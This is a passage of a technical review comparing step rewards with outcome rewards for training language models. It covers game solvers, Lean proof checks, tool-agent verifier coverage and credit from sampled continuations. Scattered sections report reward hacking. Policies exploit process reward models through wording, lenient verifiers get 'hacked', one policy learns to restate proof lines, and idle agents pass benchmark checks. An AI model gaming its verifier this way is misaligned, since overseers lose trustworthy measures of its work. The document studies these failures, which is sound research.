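These benchmarks score whole solutions, so their results can't be read directly as error rates for a step reward. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, independently of one another, would accept only 35% of flawless ten-step solutions. Accepting 80% of them would correspond to wrongly rejecting about 2% of correct steps. The benchmarks also use a fixed set of solutions, whereas a verifier that provides step rewards has to score whatever the current policy writes.

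### Which conclusions carry over to step rewards

Most of this evidence concerns outcome rewards. Rad, Egashira, Plesner, Zhu and Kang, and Zhang all trained models with one score per complete response.

The central comparison should also hold for step rewards, because it didn't depend on the reward coming at the end. With a discount of zero, each state is a choice like the one in the three-action example, and training favours whichever action the verifier accepts most often. The error rate should still drift, and step rewards add another source of drift. As the policy changes, it reaches new states, and a verifier that was reliable on the old ones may be unreliable on the new ones.

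Nobody has tested whether policies find loopholes faster under step rewards. It seems likely, because the reward goes directly to the step that triggers the verifier's error.

False negatives may not be as mild in step verifiers as they are in final-answer checks. A model whose final answer is rejected for its format can write the same answer differently, but if a step verifier always rejects a necessary step, such as an unusual but valid construction in a proof, the model may have no other way to finish. With a discount of zero, the policy would learn to avoid that step even though the task depends on it. It is also unknown whether an exact check on one update in ten would be enough to make up for a faulty step verifier.

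Some evidence comes from process reward models, whose scores policies have learned to exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses, which means much of the gain came from wording rather than better reasoning. In another, Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model's score as the reward for the whole response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school problems.

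The most direct test so far is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which starts with an exact verifier of the reasoning process and degrades it in controlled ways during training. The errors it introduces depend on the meaning of a step and are not random. Overly strict verifiers did damage, but overly lenient ones did more damage for the same amount of corruption. Rad and colleagues found the same asymmetry with outcome rewards.

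## Experiments in which solvers and judges score each action

Yuan and colleagues used games, which in the current version of their paper are Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. These games suit step rewards well because a solver can score every move. Other researchers have based step rewards on a proof checker, written rules or the judgments of general-purpose language models, and their gains are smaller or harder to interpret.

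### From solver verdicts to updates

In each state, the solver computes the set of best actions. The model then writes four candidate responses, each with reasoning and a final move. A move from the best set scores +1, any other legal move scores 0, and an illegal move scores −1.

The trainer compares each score with the average of the four and drops the group if all four are equal. To continue the game, it plays one of the top-scored candidates at random. It trains the policy on every candidate in the remaining groups, including those it did not play.

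| Scores of the four candidates | Scores minus their average |
|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |

The third row shows a weakness of the scheme. If no candidate makes progress but one is illegal, the update makes the three useless moves more likely. In Sokoban, one of those moves may push a box permanently into a corner, and the trainer may play it.

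Scoring candidate actions in the same state produces many more usable comparisons than scoring whole games. If a policy picks a right fill with probability 0.9 in every state of a 40-fill Sudoku, about 34% of groups of four candidates will contain both right and wrong fills, so one game provides about 14 informative groups. The same policy playing alone would solve only 1.5% of puzzles, and about 6% of GRPO groups of four complete games would contain a success.

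### Results on the games

The table compares the share of games solved after training on solver verdicts with the share solved after GRPO training on outcome rewards.

| Game | Solver verdicts | GRPO with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 28.4% | 12.2% |
| Sudoku | 80.6% | 29.0% |
| Minesweeper | 32.6% | 4.2% |

The gap is largest in Sudoku, where a small change in accuracy per move has a large effect on the success rate. If the 40 fills were independent, a 29.0% success rate would mean about one mistake in 33 fills, and an 80.6% rate would mean about one in 186.

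In the first version of the paper, the gaps were much smaller. Solver verdicts led to success rates of 56.3% in Sudoku and 10.4% in Minesweeper, compared with 48.4% and 3.9% for outcome rewards. That version scored one action per state and compared it with the actions taken at the same turn in up to 127 other games, which had started from different positions. A right move in an easy position therefore got as much credit as a right move in a hard one. Comparing four moves from one position removes this noise, which probably explains part of the improvement. However, the Sudoku result for outcome rewards also changed between versions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

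The first version also tested step credit based on state values, each estimated from 100 sampled continuations. The model trained this way solved 34.7% of Sudoku puzzles, fewer than the model trained with outcome rewards. Yuan and colleagues blame noise in the estimates. Another possible cause is that the model generated the continuations with its reasoning mode off but was trained with it on. A position that the model could finish with reasoning might have been valued too low because the model often failed to finish it without reasoning.

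### What else could explain the gap

The two methods differ in how much text they generate as well as in how well they assign credit. Sampling four candidates per turn takes about four times as many responses as playing one game normally, and Yuan and colleagues did not match the amounts of text.

The solver also supplies information that outcome rewards lack. A Sudoku with 40 cells to fill can yield 160 verdicts under the new method but only one under an outcome reward. The verdicts also determine which move the trainer plays, so the policy practises on better positions than it would reach alone. An experiment could separate this effect from that of step credit by using the solver only to choose moves and rewarding the policy only for outcomes.

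The reported spreads come from evaluating a trained model several times, so they do not include the variation between training runs. A different random seed is unlikely to close the 52-point gap in Sudoku, but the 16-point gap in Sokoban is less certain.

Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with direct imitation, in which the model is fine-tuned to produce the solver's best moves. Imitation would help even in states where all four candidates are wrong, which produce no useful credit under their method. But the solver supplies only the move, while the model has to write the reasoning that leads to it. A fairer baseline would therefore be to fine-tune the model on its own responses that end in an approved move. As the earlier analysis of exact verifiers showed, the first update of solver-scored training is already close to this, so the comparison would measure how much the reinforcement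 learning adds.

### Transfer to other tasks

In the first version, Yuan and colleagues tested whether training a 4-billion-parameter model on a game improved its reasoning on other tasks. They averaged its scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Before this training, the model averaged 60.9.

| Training game | Outcome rewards | Sampled continuations | Solver verdicts |
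|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 61.2 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Sudoku | 61.4 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Minesweeper | 61.5 | 61.4 | 62.6 |

Solver verdicts produced the highest average for every game, but the gains over the untrained model were only 1.2 to 1.7 points. For the Sudoku model, about 70% of the gain came from one set of graduate-level science questions, where its score rose from 43.1% to 50.2%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that eliminating digits in Sudoku resembles eliminating options in a multiple-choice question. On the other six benchmarks, this model gained about half a point on average. The largest gain on either of two competition sets was 3.3 points, or one more problem out of 30.

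On household tasks in a text-based simulator, success rose from 24.2% to between 25.6% and 28.6%, depending on the training game. On online shopping tasks, it rose from 1.4% to at most 2.2% (from 7 to 11 of 500 tasks). Some of what the model learned from the games seems to have carried over to other tasks, but the effect is small.

Most agent tasks have no exact solver, so Yuan and colleagues tried approximating one with an expert model that sees hidden information about the task. They tested this on tau²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle simulated customer-service requests.

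Information hidden from the agent makes the expert better at recognising the right final action, but it could also distort the step rewards. Suppose an agent has to look up an order before issuing a refund. An expert that already knows the order might treat the lookup as unnecessary, or approve an agent that guesses the order number correctly. The expert therefore has to judge what the agent should do given only what the agent knows.

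### Weak search and flipped labels

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of verifier quality in two ways. First, they weakened the search that scored moves in Tic-Tac-Toe. The search estimates a move's value by simulating possible continuations, and the verifier approves only the move with the highest estimate. The table gives the trained model's average result against a strong opponent, where perfect play earns 0, and its average on the seven reasoning benchmarks.

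| Training | Moving first | Moving second | Reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.9 |
| Outcome rewards | −0.18 | −0.21 | 61.2 |
| Search with 100 simulations | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.5 |
| Search with 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.9 |
| Search with 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.2 |

With 100 simulations, the model played worse than before training and scored lower on all seven benchmarks. With 1,000, it already did better than with outcome rewards.

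The weak search was probably often wrong. If it spread 100 simulations evenly over the nine opening moves, each estimate would come from about 11 simulations and have a standard error of up to 0.3, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Even a strong search would make errors, because the verifier approves only the opening with the highest estimate, although all nine lead to a draw with perfect play. The number of simulations can't be converted directly into an error rate, so the three settings do not test whether gradient bias grows linearly with the error rate.

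In the revised version, Yuan and colleagues flipped a share of the solver's labels in Sokoban instead.

| Labels flipped | Youden's index $J$ | Sokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 28.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 14.6% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 16.8% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | – | 12.2% |

The values of $J$ are calculated as if each label were either right or wrong, which simplifies the three-level reward. Flipping 20% of the labels removed most of the advantage over outcome rewards. Flipping 40% should have done more damage, because it leaves only a third as much signal as flipping 20%, but the model did slightly better than it did with 20% flipped.

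This reversal is probably due to chance. If each model had played 500 test games, the standard error of the 2.2-point difference would be about 2.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. A single run per setting would not be enough to rank them.

The steep fall between 0% and 20% may come from false comparisons between equally good moves. With exact labels, a group of four equally good moves produces no update. With 20% of two-level labels flipped, such a group appears to contain both good and bad moves 59% of the time, and the update is then pure noise. At 40%, this happens 84% of the time. Most of the increase in false comparisons therefore occurs between 0% and 20%, although the remaining signal keeps shrinking after that.

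Flipped labels might also affect which positions the policy trains on. If the trainer uses the flipped labels to choose the move it plays, the share of right moves in the earlier example would fall from 94% to 76% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 59% with 40% flipped. At 40%, the policy would train on positions much like those it reaches by itself, which could offset part of the damage from the noise, though nobody has tested this explanation.

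Random flips don't favour particular moves, and both noisy Sokoban models still finished above the outcome-reward baseline. A weak search, however, may repeatedly overrate the same kind of move, such as a trap that works only if the opponent replies badly. The policy can learn to prefer such moves, which would explain why the one trained with the weak search fell below its starting level. The two tests used different games and the error rate of the weak search is unknown, so the comparison is loose.

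The controlled study *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* supports the distinction. In its experiments, the verifier's selection error on a fixed grid of test cases predicted whether a policy would exploit the verifier, but the accuracy of the reward did not. A trainer can measure selection error before training and without a policy model. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and several settings had only one training run.

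### Proof steps checked by Lean

Lean is a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof consists largely of tactics, which are commands that transform the statement still to be proved, and Lean reports which tactics cause errors. Kim and Yun (2026) used these reports as step rewards for two 7-billion-parameter models in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

Kim and Yun give each tactic in a finished proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, while the tactic with the error and all later ones count as wrong and score −0.1. They subtract the group's success rate from these scores and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually determines the kind of tactic.

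Take four proof attempts of which one succeeds. The advantages are then as follows.

| Token | From the outcome | From the tactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a tactic in the finished proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Start of a valid tactic in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| Start of a tactic at or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

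The difference between a valid tactic and a failing one is only 0.05. Most of the added credit depends on whether the whole proof succeeded, so the method mainly gives the outcome more weight at the start of each tactic. But when all four attempts fail, the outcome part is zero, and the 0.05 difference is the only signal that distinguishes the tactics.

The next table gives the share of theorems proved within 64 attempts on the benchmarks MiniF2F (244 competition-level test problems) and ProofNet (186 undergraduate-level test problems).

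| Model and training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| STP-Lean, outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| STP-Lean, tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| STP-Lean, both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, before training | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, outcome only | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, tactics only | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, both | 57.8% | 18.5% |

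The combination matched or beat outcome rewards in every case, but its largest lead was 1.3 points, or about three theorems. Tactic scores alone did worse than outcome rewards for STP-Lean, even though they include the outcome by giving finished proofs a score of 1.

One of Kim and Yun's ablations suggests that Lean's checks of individual tactics contributed little on MiniF2F. They gave valid and failing tactics the same penalty, so the extra reward depended only on the outcome. With 32 attempts per problem, this version proved 57.7% of MiniF2F theorems, compared with 57.1% for the full method and 55.7% for ordinary GRPO. On ProofNet it proved 17.6%, compared with 18.6% for the full method and 17.4% for GRPO. The checks may have helped there, though a difference of one percentage point on ProofNet is about two theorems.

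Giving each tactic the sum of its own score and all later scores in the proof worked less well than giving it only its own score. With 64 attempts, the STP-Lean model proved 57.5% of MiniF2F theorems with summed scores and 59.2% with individual scores. Kim and Yun found the summed version unstable, and Cheng and colleagues found similar instability when they summed scores from a judge.

Kim and Yun also describe a failure in a real system that an exact verifier cannot prevent, like the one in the proof task with safe restatements. On an olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and simplified the results. Lean accepted all of these tactics. The model then called a procedure for linear integer arithmetic, which couldn't handle the remaining goal, so the proof failed. The larger penalty started at that call, although the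 unproductive plan began much earlier.

Kim and Yun also counted any proof that Lean took more than 15 seconds to check as a failure, so a valid proof can be a false negative. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. They suggest that the shorter limits encouraged simpler proofs.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested whether other information from Lean could improve on a reward for success or failure. A reward based on the number of tactics gave slight gains. Two others, one based on how much each tactic reduced the number of open goals and one on how powerful the tactics were, did slightly worse than the success-or-failure reward. The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress, because a useful tactic often splits one hard goal into two easier ones. The method combined these measures into an overall reward, so they are closer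 to graded outcome rewards than to credit for each tactic.

### Rules for structured reasoning

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, studied the task of assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, a professional judgement that follows written guidelines. The guidelines specify the criteria and how the answers lead to a final rating, so a program can check both the individual decisions and whether the rating follows from them.

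Training with these checks gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) 6.5% higher than training with verifiable outcome rewards. The final ratings also agreed much better with the steps. This task avoids much of the conflict between correct steps and final success, because the guideline defines the rating through the steps and restating a finding doesn't answer the next question on the path.

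Other designs apply such checks to less rigid tasks. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first fine-tunes a model to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with known facts. The reward combines these checks with the accuracy of the final prediction, and the weights on different kinds of claim change as the model improves. The approach needs a suitable format and reliable facts for every claim it scores.

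*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its solution as functions that a program can run and test. A solution with the right final answer keeps all the credit for its tested steps, while one with a wrong answer keeps a quarter. This partial credit distinguishes the responses even when every answer in a group is wrong. The weights ensure that a wrong answer with perfect steps earns less than any right answer. According to the paper, this ordering holds for total rewards but not necessarily for individual tokens once the algorithm has normalised the credit within each part of a solution.

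### A general-purpose judge on a robot task

Proof checkers and rulebooks usually cannot score a robot's intermediate actions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used a general model that had not been trained as a reward model. Judges ordinarily write down one score, but here the score is the average of 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model splits its probability between two scores, the result falls between them.

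They tested this as a reward on one simulated task, which involves a bottle of ketchup. After each attempt, a 35-billion-parameter vision-language model looked at ten frames of the recording and estimated the robot's progress $\rho_t$ at each point. The reward was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda\rho_t$$

with $\lambda = 1$, where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward for success. Averaged over five training runs, the robot needed about 1.8 times fewer steps in the simulator to reach the same success rate, for targets between 20% and 60%. Its final success rate was 76%, compared with 69% for the ordinary reward alone.

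The formula rewards the level of progress at every step, while potential-based shaping would reward the change in progress. A robot that hovers near the goal for ten steps at a progress of 0.9 would collect an extra 9 before discounting, compared with a single reward of 1 for success. By default, Kwok and colleagues add the progress reward only to successful attempts, so hovering without finishing earns nothing extra. A slow success can still earn more than a quick one, and with this default the progress reward adds no signal until the robot sometimes succeeds.

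In recordings of robots, the judge's progress estimates rose steadily over time, with a rank correlation of 0.966 with frame order. This is limited evidence of good judgement, because a score that simply increased with time would have a correlation of 1. On coding tasks, the correlation was 0.85 for successful attempts and still 0.77 for failed ones.

The robot result also does not transfer directly to policy-gradient training of language models. The robot training used soft actor-critic, which stores past attempts and learns a value function from them, so it can use each progress score many times. When Kwok and colleagues added the judge to GRPO on mathematics problems, sample efficiency improved only about 1.1-fold over three runs. In that experiment the judge compared complete responses and gave each a single score, so it tested graded outcome rewards.

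## How much of a task the verifier can check

The solvers in the puzzle games scored every move, but most verifiers for tool-using agents check far fewer actions. For example, a shop's customer-service agent exchanging a chair looks up the customer, the order and the replacement product, then calls a tool to record the exchange, which is the only call that changes the shop's database.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from tasks like this one. An agent earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the only correct result and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. If a trainer took step rewards from this verifier by comparing the database with the correct result after every call, the exchange would earn the whole reward and the three look-ups would earn nothing, although the agent could not have made the exchange without them.

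### Verifier coverage

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, measure this gap with a ratio, which we can call verifier coverage:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

Coverage is $k/C$, where $C$ is the number of steps that success requires and $k$ is the number of those steps whose correctness the verifier reports separately. If the verifier reports on only one step, coverage is 1/5 = 0.2 in a chain of five steps and 1/8 = 0.125 in a chain of eight. A solver that scores all 40 fills of a Sudoku has a coverage of 1.

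Zhou and colleagues measured $k$ and $C$ on the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the benchmark. For $k$, they calculated each turn's share of the progress towards the correct database and converted the shares into an effective number of turns, which is 1 if a single turn makes all the progress and 4 if four turns contribute equally. The median was 1.00, and in 98% of attempts all the progress came from one turn.

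Coverage, $C$, depends on what counts as a step. The median successful attempt, out of 16, used eight tool calls, which gives a coverage of 0.125. If we count only the final change and the look-ups that supplied its details, the median is six and coverage is 0.167. The look-ups were necessary because the customer's instructions did not include 72 of the 76 identifiers in the final changes.

The ratio counts all steps equally, whether or not the agent has trouble with them. If an agent always retrieves the right order and its only mistakes are in choosing the replacement, it loses little when the retrieval earns no credit.

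### Why look-ups earn nothing

A state-based verifier compares the database before and after an action. It can't distinguish looking up the right order from looking up the wrong one, because neither changes the database. It can therefore check at most the share of required steps that change the database, unless the trainer adds labels or a judge.

Rewarding every look-up doesn't solve the problem. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) gave an airline agent 0.3 for each call that only read data, along with rewards for other kinds of call. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. Look-ups were equally common in successful and failed attempts (50.1% and 50.0%), so the researchers set their reward to zero. With this and other changes, the model reached 66.7%. The look-up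 reward was probably not the main cause of the drop, since in a similar comparison with a larger model, they attributed about 70% of the shortfall relative to outcome rewards to a lower learning rate.

The value of a look-up depends on the goal and on what the agent already knows. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selects the wrong product and then checks whether that product is in stock. The stock check doesn't help the customer, but the mistake was the earlier selection.

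A final-state check can also pass an agent that skipped the look-ups. *τ-bench* includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct final database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an agent checks one charge and then refunds a different one with the same details. The refund can be correct even though the agent had no evidence for it.

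Some verifiers check more often. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of conversations with simulated services, compares states after every user turn. Zhou and colleagues found that this exposes a median of two steps in a chain of five or six, which they round to a coverage of 0.4. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) show in *CAREFUL-Bench* that the checker also requires every result of the reference solution's calls to appear among the agent's results, so an agent that skips a necessary look-up can fail the turn. Since 532 of the 1,142 reference calls in the main category are look-ups, a trainer who used these results could score many more steps than the state comparison exposes. However, the list of reference calls is an added label that few real tasks have.

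### Five ways of assigning credit

With so little coverage, a trainer has to decide which turns should share the credit for the final result. Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of assigning it, using a 14-billion-parameter model on the retail tasks. For each random seed, they collected one batch of 48 attempts and trained a separate copy of the model on it with each method, so the copies learned from the same actions with different rewards. They stopped after one policy update because after that each copy would have collected different attempts.

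One method used the ordinary pass-or-fail reward and gave every turn the attempt's full group advantage. The others used a graded outcome reward, based on how much of the database ended up correct:

- **Graded, even:** every turn gets the full advantage.
- **Three levels, even:** the same, but with the reward rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **Graded, progress turns:** the turns divide the advantage in proportion to their progress, so nearly all of it goes to the final database change.
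- **Graded, random turns:** the trainer moves the shares from the progress turns to random turns.

The last method, the shuffled-credit control, keeps the credit just as concentrated but removes the information about which turn made progress. If concentrated credit helps because it goes to the right turn, shuffling should remove the benefit.

The table gives the share of the necessary database changes that each model got right on 19 held-out tasks, with four attempts per task.

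| Method | Held-out score | Difference from graded, even |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Pass or fail, even | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded, even | 0.563 | – |
| Three levels, even | 0.560 | −0.003 |
| Graded, progress turns | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded, random turns (four of the five seeds) | 0.513 | −0.052 |

The graded reward's lead of 0.079 over the pass-or-fail reward comes from the grading, since both methods spread credit evenly. With graded rewards, about 90% of groups produced an update, compared with 65% with pass or fail, because attempts that all fail can still differ in how much they got right. The 95% interval for the lead is wide, from 0.009 to 0.149. The pass-or-fail reward left the model worse than before training on four of five seeds, but one update is too little to show that it would keep making the model worse.

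Concentrating credit on progress turns did worse than spreading it evenly in all five seeds. However, the difference was at most 0.011 in two of them, and a 95% interval from the five differences runs from −0.118 to +0.013. The share of tasks completed was 34.0% with concentrated credit and 40.3% with evenly spread credit, a difference that is just significant at the 5% level.

Random turns did about as badly as progress turns. On the four seeds they share, random turns scored 0.014 higher, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.10, so choosing the right turns could still help or hurt moderately. Evaluations on this benchmark are very noisy. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated the same four trained models again, the scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16. Evaluating all the methods in the same session removes the noise they share, but not the chance variation in each model's attempts.

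### Bias on progress turns, noise on random ones

Zhou and colleagues attribute both losses to limited coverage. Crediting a single turn, wherever it falls in the chain, covers only one of five to eight steps and leaves the rest without credit.

For progress turns, concentrating the credit on the final change biases the gradient relative to final success. The policy gradient of an outcome reward credits every action with the result, and concentrating the credit removes the terms for the look-ups from the sum. The same problem arose with a discount of zero in the example of the agent that reads a file before editing it.

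If an attempt has $n$ turns and its advantage $A$ goes to one at random, each turn receives $A/n$ on average, so the average update before clipping is the same as if every turn had received $A/n$. Random placement leaves no step out in the long run, but it adds noise, which matters a lot when a model makes one update from 48 attempts. Similar scores for random and progress turns may therefore have different causes.

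The total credit also differed. In an eight-turn attempt with an advantage of 1, the total is 8 when credit is spread evenly and 1 when it is concentrated. Zhou and colleagues clipped the gradient norm, and the clipping took effect in every logged pass, so the updates were about the same size. But only their later tests held the total credit fixed.

### When targeted credit wins in a synthetic task

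One of these tests used a small artificial task in which the coverage can vary. A small network chooses one of ten actions on each of 12 turns. Some turns form a hidden chain, and a turn in the chain counts only if all the earlier ones in the chain were right. The targeted method gives each exposed step its own reward and puts the remaining outcome credit on the last step of the chain. Both methods assign the same total credit.

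| Coverage $V_d$ | Targeted score minus even score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 1 | +0.36 |

Zhou and colleagues report a crossover at 0.81, where a straight line between the last two points crosses zero. The crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of four to ten steps, and rose to about 0.95 when the steps did not depend on one another. The score with even credit stayed at 0.53 throughout, while the score with targeted credit rose from 0.10 to 0.89.

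The crossover depends on the targeted method giving no credit to most unexposed steps. A trainer could instead keep the outcome credit on every step and add the step rewards to it, which might help at a much lower coverage. The language-model experiments also didn't reproduce the crossover. When Zhou and colleagues raised the coverage for an 8-billion-parameter model by supplying correct labels for look-ups, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. A trainer therefore can't use a coverage of 0.81 as a threshold for a real agent.

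### Other benchmarks and models

Concentrated credit also did worse than even credit on BFCL. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight seeds, the success rate was 3.6 points lower when training credited only the steps that the state comparison exposes, and 3.4 points lower when it credited random turns.

Zhou and colleagues tested another model family using ToolACE-2-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 specialised for tool use. The first eight seeds gave a loss of 3.4 points, with an interval that just included zero. A further 20 seeds gave a loss of 5.4 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 7.3. A replication added four seeds, and the loss over all 32 was 4.8 points. This is much stronger evidence than the five retail seeds provide.

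They then varied the number of turns that share the credit, using the batches from the 20-seed run. Every row except the last has the same total credit.

| Turns that receive credit | Effective number of turns | Success rate compared with an equal share for all turns |
|---|---|---|
| The turn with the most visible progress | 1 | −4.8 points |
| Steps exposed by the state comparison | about 3 | −1.7 |
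| Random turns | about 3 | −0.3 |
| Every tool call | 5–6 | +1.0 |
| All turns, equal shares | all | – |
| All turns, full advantage each | all | +3.3 |

Giving credit to more of the chain removed the loss, as the coverage explanation predicts. Assigning credit to random turns scored within 0.3 points of dividing it into equal shares, which fits the calculation that both give the same average update. The difference between crediting random turns and crediting exposed turns was too small to distinguish from chance.

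The amount of credit also matters. In the last row, giving every turn the full advantage added another 3.3 points, perhaps partly because it gives more weight to longer attempts. In the earlier BFCL comparison, only even credit had this larger total, so the 3.4-point loss with random turns may come mostly from the smaller total. A smaller total does not explain the 4.8-point loss in the first row.

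Look-ups can also regain their share of the credit if each turn is weighted by all the progress from that turn onwards, because a look-up then shares the credit for the change it made possible. When Zhou and colleagues tested this on BFCL with five seeds, the success rate was 4.5 points higher than with credit only for exposed steps and 2.5 points higher than with equal shares, though the second difference could be chance. On the retail tasks, there was no difference between methods for the 4-billion-parameter model, which completed the necessary chain in only 24% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

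### Adding information about the steps

Zhou and colleagues conclude that spreading the reward evenly should be the default when a verifier checks only the final state. Their language-model experiments support this for a trainer who has one result per attempt and must decide how to divide it. The experiments cover a single policy update, so they don't show which method would produce the better agent after hundreds of updates.

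They also don't test the kind of step reward that the game solvers provide. Suppose the agent retrieves the right order but chooses the wrong replacement, and the attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The trainer can split this penalty evenly or put more of it on one action, but neither action can get positive credit. A verifier that checks every call could reward the retrieval and penalise the choice in the same attempt. This would add information about the steps that the progress and random methods didn't have.

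High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In the proof task where the verifier always accepted a restated line, it checked every step, and the policy learned to restate lines.

Several methods give information about look-ups that a state comparison can't. *IG-Search* (2026) scores a search by how much the retrieved documents raise the model's confidence in the right answer, compared with documents retrieved for unrelated questions. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check which documents cited in an answer support the facts it needs, then credit the search that first found each supporting document. In their data, 7% of the steps in failed attempts had found useful evidence.

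*STAMP* keeps the outcome advantage on every step and changes it by at most 10%. A useful search in a failed attempt might have an advantage of −0.53 instead of −0.58. Accuracy on three web-search benchmarks was 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points higher than with GRPO. Without the cap on each step's credit, accuracy fell below GRPO on all three, which fits the finding that concentrated credit is harmful. The size of the gains is less certain, because with a cap of 5% instead of 10%, the model did worse than GRPO on two of the three benchmarks. Such a small change in the advantages should hardly matter, so the differences probably include a lot of variation between runs.

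Diao and colleagues also keep the outcome advantage and add a limited correction to individual actions. A language-model judge rates each selected action using only the information available to the agent at the time, so it doesn't lower the stock check's rating because of the earlier choice of product. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks, but led by only 0.4 points on τ²-bench. The competing agents were trained differently, so the scores do not isolate the effect of step credit.

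The best evidence that where credit is placed can matter comes from Li and colleagues' method, which links the outcome verifier's separate checks to the actions that contributed to their results. A look-up can earn credit if it revealed a fact that the verifier checks. In the comparison above, using random links removed nearly all of the method's gain over outcome rewards. On the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, the method scored 56.6%, against 51.3% for the best alternative and 39.1% for GRPO. Unlike the progress-turn method, it keeps the outcome credit on every action, so a look-up without a link still receives that credit.

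## What step rewards cost in computation

When the only verifier checks final answers, a trainer can still reward each step by sampling continuations from before and after it and measuring the change in their success rate. However, sampling these continuations can take up most of the computation in training, and the same computation could run many more updates with a plain outcome reward.

### How continuations score a solution

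*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) brought this method into the reinforcement learning of language models. A 2015 algorithm had used the same idea, but it needed an environment that could return to an earlier state, and few can. With a language model, returning to an earlier state only requires using the unfinished text as the prompt.

From state $s$, the trainer samples $K$ continuations with outcome rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ and computes

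$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

For the last step, the solution's own outcome replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. The trainer then discards the continuations. Each estimate is correct on average even with $K=1$, so the average policy gradient still equals the gradient of expected success, and a larger $K$ only reduces the noise.

Singh and colleagues cut each solution into six segments at five fixed positions and sample four continuations at each cut. They set the value of the bare prompt to 0.5 and add the change in value to the GRPO advantage. A solution that ends in a wrong answer has a group advantage of −1 if half of its group succeeded.

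| Segment | Right answers from its end | Estimated chance of success | Change | Change plus group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 6 | (the solution's own answer is wrong) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Segment 4 probably contains the main mistake, and it gets the largest penalty. Segment 2 seems to have helped, but it still loses probability because the group advantage outweighs its credit. It would gain probability in VinePPO, which uses the change alone. Segment 2's +0.25 could be due to chance, since an estimate from four continuations has a standard error of 0.25 when the true success rate is 0.5.

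Cutting a solution at five points and generating four continuations from each gives 20 continuations per solution. If the cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation ends about where the solution did, the average continuation is half as long as the solution. The 20 continuations together are then as long as ten solutions and make up 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. Singh and colleagues also measured a share of 91%.

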